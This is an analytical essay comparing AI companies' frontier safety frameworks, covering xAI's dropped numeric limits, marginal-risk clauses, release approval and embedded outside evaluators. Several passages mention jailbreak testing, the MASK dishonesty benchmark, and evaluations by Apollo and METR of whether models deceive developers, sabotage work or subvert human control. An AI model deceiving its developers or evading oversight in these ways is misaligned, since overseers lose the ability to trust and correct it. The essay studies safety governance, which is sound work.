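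Needing several answers gives less protection if retrying is easy. An attacker who needed answers to five separate questions, and could ask each only once, would have about a 1 in 3 million chance of getting all five at a 5 percent answer rate. With 45 attempts at each question, the chance would rise to 59 percent, again assuming independence. To estimate risk from the answer rate, xAI would have needed to know how many people would try, how persistent they would be, and how much each answer would help them. The framework gives none of these figures and doesn't explain why xAI chose 1 in 20 over 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

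### How xAI applied the limits, then dropped them

xAI has treated its MASK limit as flexible. It said that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, did not raise serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. This explanation suggests that the model did not comfortably pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the criterion applied to every deployment, whatever the model was for. Excusing a coding agent from a test meant to address loss of control is also strange, since an agent that can run code has more ways to cause harm than a chatbot.

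The post adds that xAI didn't say whether it had met the 1-in-20 limit. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) does report results from a different set of questions, made up of thousands of requests for help with a wide range of crimes, translated into several languages. xAI asked these questions plainly, then with a jailbreak in the user's message, and then with one in the system message, which carries the developer's instructions. Another model judged whether Grok had correctly refused.

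In April 2026, while the limits were still in force, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model wrongly answered between 0 and 2 percent of such requests in chat, even with jailbreaks. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent, it failed to refuse 30 percent of the time. That is six times the 5 percent limit, but the limit covered only xAI's own biology and chemistry questions. The company could therefore report the result, say that it would explore further safeguards, and remain within its framework.

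The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, 2026 no longer has either number or the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark. xAI now applies acceptance criteria "incorporating a margin of security" to each risk and to the overall risk. Its final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework mentions risk tiers for each kind of danger but doesn't list them, so a reader can't tell what the margin is measured from.

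In some ways the new rule is stricter. The old limits applied only to deployment, whereas xAI now promises not to continue developing or using a model unless it finds the risks acceptable. It will do a full risk assessment at least once a year, and may run further tests after a serious incident or when it has reason to think its grounds for accepting a risk have changed. It also promises to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. xAI could use these estimates to set a maximum probability, but it hasn't published one.

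xAI's June framework also has a rule for ending an emergency shutdown, which few companies address. If running a system would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the likelihood of a risk, xAI may shut it down until the company has developed "a more targeted response". The framework doesn't require xAI to show that the response works.

xAI doesn't explain in the new framework why it removed the numbers. One possible reason is that a company with a numeric limit is easier to catch breaking it, and California can now fine developers for violating their own frameworks. xAI could also argue that the old limits were poor measures of risk. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called them "near-meaningless", so their removal may have made Grok no more dangerous. But the same critic could object to the release of Grok Code Fast 1 only because xAI had published a number. If xAI now releases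 a model with similar results, an outsider would have to argue with its overall judgment instead.

The company still runs tests of this kind. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, has sections on jailbreaks, refusals to help with weapons, and a revised version of MASK. Five days later, the company corrected several of the card's results, including the one for MASK. The June framework doesn't set a required score for any of these tests.

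### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA

METR compared the wording of all twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. Of these four companies, Meta had the clearest rule for stopping. It started from particular catastrophes and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario leading to one of them. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skills become able to reliably carry out complex laboratory work in biology. Meta would stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

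To apply this rule, Meta has to decide whether the model uniquely enables the scenario, and then whether its safeguards have mitigated the risk. The model might not uniquely enable the scenario if people could do the same thing with another tool. Testers can assess this fairly concretely by observing whether groups of novices complete a laboratory procedure with and without the model. METR's excerpts give no comparable test for whether the safeguards have mitigated the risk. Meta defined its lower thresholds, high and moderate, by how much the model would help someone toward a scenario.

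Microsoft rated each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical, and used the rating to choose safeguards and make decisions about deployment. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model rated medium gives some help to an expert working on a known threat. A model rated high gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert developing a new threat, or to someone with moderate skills developing a known one. A model rated critical might significantly lower the barriers for a person with little skill.

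These descriptions distinguish between kinds of attacker, so they are more informative than a bare scale. But the boundary between medium and high can still depend on the difference between "some assistance" and "meaningful uplift". Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because it wanted flexibility while the science of assessing these risks was young.

Microsoft's low rating applies to a model that gives only publicly available information about such weapons or doesn't respond to the questions. A model that doesn't know the answer could therefore get the same rating as one that knows it but refuses, even though a jailbreak would help an attacker only with the second. Microsoft planned to draw out a model's full capabilities during evaluation, which should distinguish the two if testers do it well.

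Amazon's rule was that when evaluations show a model has crossed a critical threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards". It didn't specify how much the safeguards have to achieve to be "appropriate". METR also found conditions for halting deployment in Amazon's framework, but none for halting development.

NVIDIA based a model's risk category on its capabilities, its intended use and how autonomously it operates. This makes sense because NVIDIA's models might end up in very different products, and the same model can be riskier in one than in another. METR didn't count NVIDIA among the nine companies with capability thresholds. It found conditions for halting development in NVIDIA's framework, but none for halting deployment.

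The remaining four frameworks vary even more. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, set thresholds for biology and cyberattacks at which a model would need substantially stronger safeguards. It also set conditions for halting both development and deployment. Magic, a coding startup, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, as xAI did, but described its dangerous capability levels as illustrative. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had conditions for halting deployment but no capability thresholds. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had neither thresholds nor halting conditions and focused on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

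The table compares the main rules. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA follow METR and describe the frameworks as of December 2025.

| Company and version | Key phrase | Form of criterion | Number for accepting a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | "strong argument" | Persuasive argument, and a weighing of risks against benefits | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "sufficiently minimize" | Persuasive argument | None |
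| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "an acceptable level" | Judgment based on several factors | None |
| xAI, December 2025 | "less than 1 out of 20" | Measured scores, with an exception for expected benefits | Under 5 percent of restricted queries answered, and under 50 percent dishonesty on MASK |
| xAI, June 2026 | "an overall judgment" | Judgment based on tests, risk estimates and a safety margin | None |
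| Meta | "uniquely enable" | Comparison with what attackers could do otherwise, then a judgment about mitigation | None |
| Microsoft | "meaningful uplift" | Qualitative rating on four levels | None |
| Amazon | "appropriate safeguards" | Judgment about safeguards once a model crosses a threshold | None |
| NVIDIA | Category depends on capability, use and autonomy | Risk category | None |

### Scoring the frameworks

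Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and who is responsible for them. For each score, the researchers quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested improvements.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company combining the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 percent, three times the median. Combining them would help least with analyzing and evaluating risk, where the score would be only 39 percent.

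One criterion in that part of the study was risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25 percent on it. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or not. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets an implicit one through its choice of safeguards, but that outsiders have trouble examining it. An explicit tolerance also makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards, as it did when xAI removed its numbers.

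Stelling and colleagues' criteria require more than a number. A company must set its threshold using a model of the risk, with a safety margin, and show why a safeguard that meets the threshold keeps the remaining risk within the company's tolerance. No company, including xAI, scored above 10 percent on quantitative thresholds for misuse safeguards. xAI had a threshold for its safeguards but no stated tolerance to connect it to.

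The study's benchmark also includes a go/no-go rule, under which a company should commit to pausing development or deployment until its safeguards reach the required level. Most frameworks instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing. This is compatible with METR's finding that nine of the twelve had conditions for halting deployment, because METR recorded whether such conditions existed, while Stelling and colleagues also considered how much discretion the company kept. Several companies promised to develop safeguards later without specifying them, so outsiders couldn't judge in advance whether they would be adequate.

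Scores like these are good evidence of what a company has committed to in writing. They can show whether an outsider could predict the company's decision, and whether a new version is weaker than the last. They are much worse evidence about safety. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, that scoring involves subjective judgment, and that written commitments may not match what companies do.

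A company's practice can be stricter or looser than its framework. OpenAI built monitoring and response limits for GPT-6 Astra that its framework didn't require, and these wouldn't count toward a score based on the text. xAI would get credit for its MASK limit even though it released Grok Code Fast 1 over that limit, with an explanation for the result. The overall percentages also depend on the weights the researchers chose. A company could raise its framework's score by describing its audit process in detail, without adding anything about how much risk is acceptable.

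Anthropic, Google and xAI have replaced their frameworks since the study, while OpenAI has kept the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also has a separate document on its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework, as well as incident response and input from outside experts.

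The scores for Anthropic (34 percent), Google and xAI therefore describe versions of their frameworks that are no longer in force. A more recent comparison, from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, covers companies' wider safety practices as well as their frameworks. Anthropic still ranked first. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

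## Can a rival's model make a risk acceptable?

A company can judge a risk acceptable without making it small. If attackers can already get the same help from another company's model, holding back a new one may protect almost nobody. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic frameworks all allow this argument, but they differ in what the company must do before relying on it.

The argument works best for misuse, because an attacker needs only one model. Someone blocked by Google's filters can try a rival's model with weaker filters. The argument is weaker for misalignment. If two companies each run a model that might sabotage their work, the second model adds to the total risk.

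### What each company allows

The marginal risk clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) covers cases where another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must meet three conditions:

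- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The clause has no rule for restoring the safeguards if the rival later improves its own or withdraws its model.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models in ordinary reviews, where none of the three conditions applies. The group could therefore decide that a weaker safeguard is enough partly because of a rival's model, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce any reduction.

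A rival's model can affect only which safeguards OpenAI considers necessary for a model rated High in biology. The rival's model can't change the rating itself, because OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026) lists rivals' public models among its factors for misuse, rather than covering them in a separate clause. Google may also accept security that only matches that of similar models, even for a model that can automate AI research. Google doesn't have to do better than the rival, announce the comparison or get special approval for it.

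Anthropic sets conditions on the argument itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems pose relatively low risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Extra disclosure rules apply if Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and goes ahead partly because of a marginal analysis. Its Risk Report must then cover:

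- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when the comparison with other models plays a major role. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk other models already pose.

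*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post in which someone at Anthropic defends the new policy, points out that the company had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on what other developers do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

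| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, as needed, until it does |
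| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The first commitment includes a rule for ending a pause, which is rare in these frameworks. The pause can end either when Anthropic makes the strong argument or when a rival catches up. If a rival catches up, Anthropic could resume with a model that is no safer than it was when the pause began.

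Neither of the first two commitments covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, because Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead and its competitors wouldn't all be safe. This may be the most dangerous situation, and it is the one in which a marginal argument would be most tempting. For this case, Anthropic has said only that it would strongly consider pausing.

The commitments also require evidence that is hard to get. Companies keep some of their best models private, as Anthropic did with Model 2, so a developer can rarely be sure what its rivals are about to finish. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

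### One model, two verdicts

The choice of test can determine whether a risk counts as acceptable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that existing AI models create a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and a new model would add 0.05 percentage points.

Under an absolute limit of 0.1 percent a year for all AI models together, the company can't release the model, because the total would be 1.05 percent, more than ten times the limit. Under a marginal test that lets each model add up to 0.1 points, the company can release it, because it would add well under that amount. The results differ, even though both tests use the same estimates, because the marginal test counts only how much this one decision would change the total danger the world faces.

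Now suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 0.05 points. Every model passes the marginal test, but the total rises to 1.5 percent. The ten new models account for 0.5 points of this, so the risk would still be five times the absolute limit if all the older models disappeared.

Repeated releases make the problem worse. If each of the ten companies releases four such models, and each model adds to the risk from those before it, the total reaches 3 percent. A test based on relative increases would allow even more. If every release may raise the risk by 5 percent of its existing level, as the first model does, the permitted increase grows with the baseline, and the total after 40 releases is about 7 percent (1 × 1.05⁴⁰).

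Even the first 0.05 points might be a lot. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report as saying that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages. If the figure is $200 billion, 0.05 points would add $10 billion a year in expected damages.

An absolute limit can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose the new model adds 0.05 percentage points of risk through misuse but helps defenders enough to remove 0.1 percentage points of the risk from other models. Releasing it would lower the total from 1 percent to 0.95 percent. The absolute limit would still block it, because the total is above 0.1 percent either way.

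### Why a lone pause might not help

The argument for these clauses is that a company controls only its own models. In the example, a company that holds back its model leaves the world with a 1 percent risk instead of 1.05 percent. But if its customers then move to a careless rival, and the rival's growth adds 0.2 points, the total will be 1.2 percent, which is higher than if the company had released its model.

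Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and dropped its old commitment to pause because of it. Every developer might prefer that they all slow down, but each has reason to continue if the others do.

This is a serious argument against requiring a company to pause under all circumstances. But it depends on a prediction about what rivals would do, and the company making the prediction profits from concluding that they would go ahead. It also depends on the rivals' behavior being fixed, when the company may be influencing it.

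In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might help other developers build powerful systems sooner. Competitors can train their own models on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation, or work out Anthropic's methods by studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry. The company wasn't sure whether faster progress increases or reduces risk overall, since faster progress might, for example, preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian countries. It called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low risk ratings.

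Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks Anthropic's lead has had a large effect on OpenAI in particular. If so, not all of the risk from rivals is "unavoidable". Suppose releasing the model in the example leads competitors to release models that add another 0.2 points. The decision to release it would then add 0.25 points in total, and the model would fail the marginal test it seemed to pass easily.

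### Would standards fall?

The main argument against the clauses is that each company could justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others. OpenAI's clause drew this criticism as soon as it appeared. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions.

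OpenAI's third condition limits how far standards can fall. Suppose three companies' filters stop 99, 95 and 60 percent of attacks, and all three follow OpenAI's rule. The first two could weaken their filters to stop just over 60 percent, but no lower, because they have to remain more protective than the third. The third company couldn't weaken its filter at all, because neither rival has a weaker one.

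The rule therefore prevents an endless downward spiral, but it lets the least careful company set the minimum for everyone. At the first company, the share of attacks that get through could rise from 1 percent to almost 40 percent. If a new developer then releases a comparable model with a filter that stops only 20 percent of attacks, the minimum falls again. An open-weight model could push the minimum close to zero, because users may be able to remove its safeguards.

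OpenAI's first condition should prevent the worst of this, since OpenAI can't lower its safeguards if that would meaningfully increase the overall risk. But this is also a marginal test. Each of the ten companies in the earlier example could truthfully say that 0.05 points wasn't a meaningful increase, and the total would still rise by half. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to limit the combined increase, or at least define "meaningfully" with a number.

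The second condition, public acknowledgment, may do the most good in practice because it would let critics and regulators check the comparison and would make the company defend its decision. But it has no effect if rivals' models influence the Safety Advisory Group only through its ordinary review.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its separate document on legal obligations, contains another possible protection. Under it, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. The rules for accepting residual risk make no exception for what competitors do. To rely on a rival's weak safeguards, OpenAI would have to argue that they make the risk "acceptable", a term the document doesn't define.

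Google's framework has the weakest protection against falling standards. If several companies each treat matching the others' security as good enough, none has a reason to improve, and one company's weak security can justify weak security at the rest. However, Google leaves rivals' models off its list of factors for misalignment and automated AI research, where a rival's model is least likely to be a substitute for Google's own.

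Anthropic's rules do more to disclose a marginal risk argument than to prevent the company from relying on one. Anthropic could report that the industry's risk is high, explain the comparison with its rivals, get the approvals and proceed. The marginal risk procedure doesn't require its safeguards to be better than its rivals', although its separate commitment on known chemical and biological weapons sets a minimum that doesn't depend on rivals.

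In the February report, Anthropic addressed the problem of ten companies each adding a little risk. It defined absolute risk as the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Under this definition, a company that adds 0.05 points would assume that nine others do the same, for a total of 0.5 points. This would make a good acceptance test if Anthropic set a maximum for the total.

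### Has any company used its clause?

No company appears to have publicly invoked its clause by early December 2026. For OpenAI, this is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used the clause, because the clause requires a public acknowledgment. OpenAI had an obvious occasion to use it in August, when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic already had a model with strong hacking abilities by then. OpenAI's announcement didn't cite competitors' safeguards, and the company tightened its own controls. It may not have been able to invoke the clause, since it would first have had to confirm that a rival's model was as capable and less well protected.

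The lack of an announcement tells outsiders much less about Google, which can count a rival's model in its favor without telling anyone.

Anthropic has assessed both marginal and absolute risk in its Risk Reports, but hasn't needed the special procedure. The disclosure rules apply only when Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high, and none of its ratings in February or August was above "low".

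Anthropic therefore avoids the procedure whenever it gives a low rating. METR (2026), an outside reviewer with access to some non-public material, found that the February report's section on automated R&D didn't adequately support its "very low" rating. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed it. This doesn't mean that Anthropic should have used the procedure, since a poorly supported "very low" is still far from "high".

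Anthropic has also shown that it will raise a rating when its own staff disagree. The Next Web reports that senior people argued on both sides before the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August. But that change triggered no new obligations under the marginal risk rules. A change to "high" would require Anthropic to explain publicly why it was continuing.

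## Who decides that the safeguards are enough?

When Anthropic rates a risk "low", the CEO and one other employee approve the rating. At OpenAI, the CEO or a delegate decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the board can reverse the decision. Google leaves model releases to an internal forum whose members it doesn't name. Outside reviewers gained much more access to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, but none of them can stop a release.

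### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, then describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews both. If the test results don't settle whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by expert testers.

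The group then sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the CEO or someone the CEO designates. Leadership accepts any residual risk and makes the final decision on deployment.

The group depends on the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so a CEO could release a model against the group's advice without violating the framework.

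Leadership can bypass the advisory group at any time, including for a routine launch. This stops the group from blocking a decision by delaying it, which matters because a dangerous model might need restricting within hours. But the framework already has a fast track for emergencies.

OpenAI's board has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. These powers cover any decision under the framework, whatever the reason for it. But the framework doesn't require the committee to review a launch beforehand, or leadership to alert the committee when it overrules the SAG.

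Employees might notice an override before the public does, because they can request a summary of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. OpenAI promises to publish its own reasoning for major deployments, but not the group's advice.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy (July 2026), the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report and the feedback, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models.

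After the CEO and RSO approve the report, they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. Anthropic created the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, and gave it the power to choose some of the directors. The board and the Trust usually learn of a decision after the CEO and RSO have made it, and have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

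The RSO has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the policy calls for the RSO's approval as well as the CEO's. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the two disagree, or who can remove the RSO. If the CEO can, the CEO might remove an RSO who withheld approval.

The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees how the company carries it out and receives reports of violations. This gives the work to someone who knows the policy well, but it also lets the person applying a rule decide what the rule means. Presumably that includes deciding whether marginal risk played a "major role".

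Anthropic has several protections against misuse of this position. Staff can report a violation to an executive who doesn't answer to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO must also go to a board member. The board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

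Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Before July 2026, it promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some of the evidence had become too sensitive to share so widely.

Anthropic can also release a model between Risk Reports. The RSO approves relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. The policy doesn't require the board or the Trust to approve these releases.

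Version 3.2, which Anthropic released in April 2026, lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and requires Anthropic to get the Trust's approval when choosing reviewers. The Trust still can't veto an ordinary release.

### Google's review bodies

Google's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) refers to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months earlier, provides some of the missing detail. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews and approves model releases, while other forums and expert reviews cover the applications Google builds with its models.

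Google also has an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. The council advises management and the board on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI, but the report doesn't give it a role in approving particular models.

The report doesn't explain who sits on the Launch Review forum, how it settles disagreements or who can overrule it. Outsiders can't tell whether the forum includes the managers responsible for releasing the model on time. It's also unclear whether the forum approves high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, which Google's framework treats separately from external releases.

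| Company | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can veto | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Staff write the reports, and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | The CEO or a delegate | The board, which can reverse the decision | The board's safety committee can demand reports. Employees can request a summary, and the public gets results for major deployments |
| **Anthropic** | Internal experts draft the Risk Report | The CEO and the RSO | The RSO, by withholding approval. The board and the Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | The board and the Trust, at least 200 employees, and the public in redacted form |
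| **Google** | Staff test the model and its safeguards | The Launch Review forum, for model releases | Not specified | The public, through model cards and safety reports |

### What outside reviewers can do

An outsider could influence a decision by blocking it, publicly disagreeing with it, or finding evidence that changes the company's mind. Anthropic and OpenAI now allow versions of the last two.

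| Reviewer | Can it block a release? | Can it publish disagreement? | Can it see unredacted evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | No | Yes, without confidential details | Yes, apart from redactions needed for legal reasons |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | No | Yes, but Anthropic can redact the supporting evidence | Yes, much of it, through access similar to an employee's |
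| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Yes, within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Some of it, depending on the assessor |

Apart from any review that the Trust requests, Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. In its August report, Anthropic still didn't think its models had crossed that threshold, so this rule had not yet required a review. The company has invited reviews anyway.

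Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals involved can't be related to, dating or living with anyone who works there. Anthropic asks them to assess the report's reasoning, explain any disagreements and judge whether the redactions are reasonable. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

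However, the review comes after the CEO and the RSO have approved the report. Reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to move toward finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may eventually require this.

**METR inside Anthropic.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions.

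The first results came in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help rivals move faster.

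This is a legitimate concern, since details of how to speed up AI research could make the race faster. METR was also allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently.

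Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

**OpenAI's embedded assessors.** In September 2026, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations. Their assignments are narrower than that promise suggests:

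- Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control and whether the company would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behavior that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
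- Transluce, a research organization, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.

None of these assignments includes judging whether the residual risk of a particular release is acceptable. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they could reveal a flaw in the evidence used to support a release without judging the release.

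The publication terms give OpenAI considerable control over what evidence Apollo can publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

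The confirmation rule could prevent Apollo from publishing a rumor or a misunderstanding. But it also restricts what Apollo can do with an employee's warning, which may be the most valuable thing an embedded assessor hears. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

Critics also object to the limits on assessors' access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack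 messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in credible evaluators, but thought the program fell short of Altman's promise.

By December 4, Apollo itself had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

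### What happened when a reviewer disagreed

In the clearest published disagreement, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated AI research. For its reviews of the report's section on this topic, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

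Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to explain their disagreements but doesn't have to answer them, change a rating or delay a model. When Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, it cited the limits of its own tests, so it's unclear whether METR's criticism contributed.

This was a relatively easy case for the company, because neither rating would have stopped it from using its models. It doesn't show what would happen if a reviewer called a risk unacceptable shortly before an important launch. OpenAI's embedded assessments had barely begun by early December. The company had released GPT-6 Astra in September even though the UK AI Security Institute hadn't been able to finish its tests.

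### Should the company decide?

An AI company's employees have followed a model through training, know which tests went wrong and can look up almost anything. An outside reviewer has to learn this from documents and interviews. Even six people with good access can examine only part of what a large AI company does. METR's 2025 pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report relied partly on written answers and interviews with key employees. If these employees had misunderstood something, METR might have repeated the mistake.

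A company can also act faster. If someone finds a jailbreak that works on every request, the company can't wait 30 days for a review before restricting the model. But this only justifies letting insiders stop a model quickly. A release can usually wait a few weeks, and the main losses would be revenue or the company's lead, along with any benefits to users in the meantime.

Internal decisions also make it clear who is responsible. If a reviewer had to approve each release, a company could blame the reviewer when something went wrong. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the safety of the company's models "remains our responsibility". But responsibility has little effect unless somebody can hold the company to it. OpenAI's board has explicit power to reverse a decision, whereas Anthropic's policy gives its board no vote on most decisions.

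The main argument against leaving the decision to the company is that the CEO is also responsible for its growth. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for several of the 2026 ratings, a CEO can choose which experts to believe and has a commercial reason to prefer the more reassuring ones. The CEO's advisers have a similar conflict of interest, since their jobs or appointments depend on the company.

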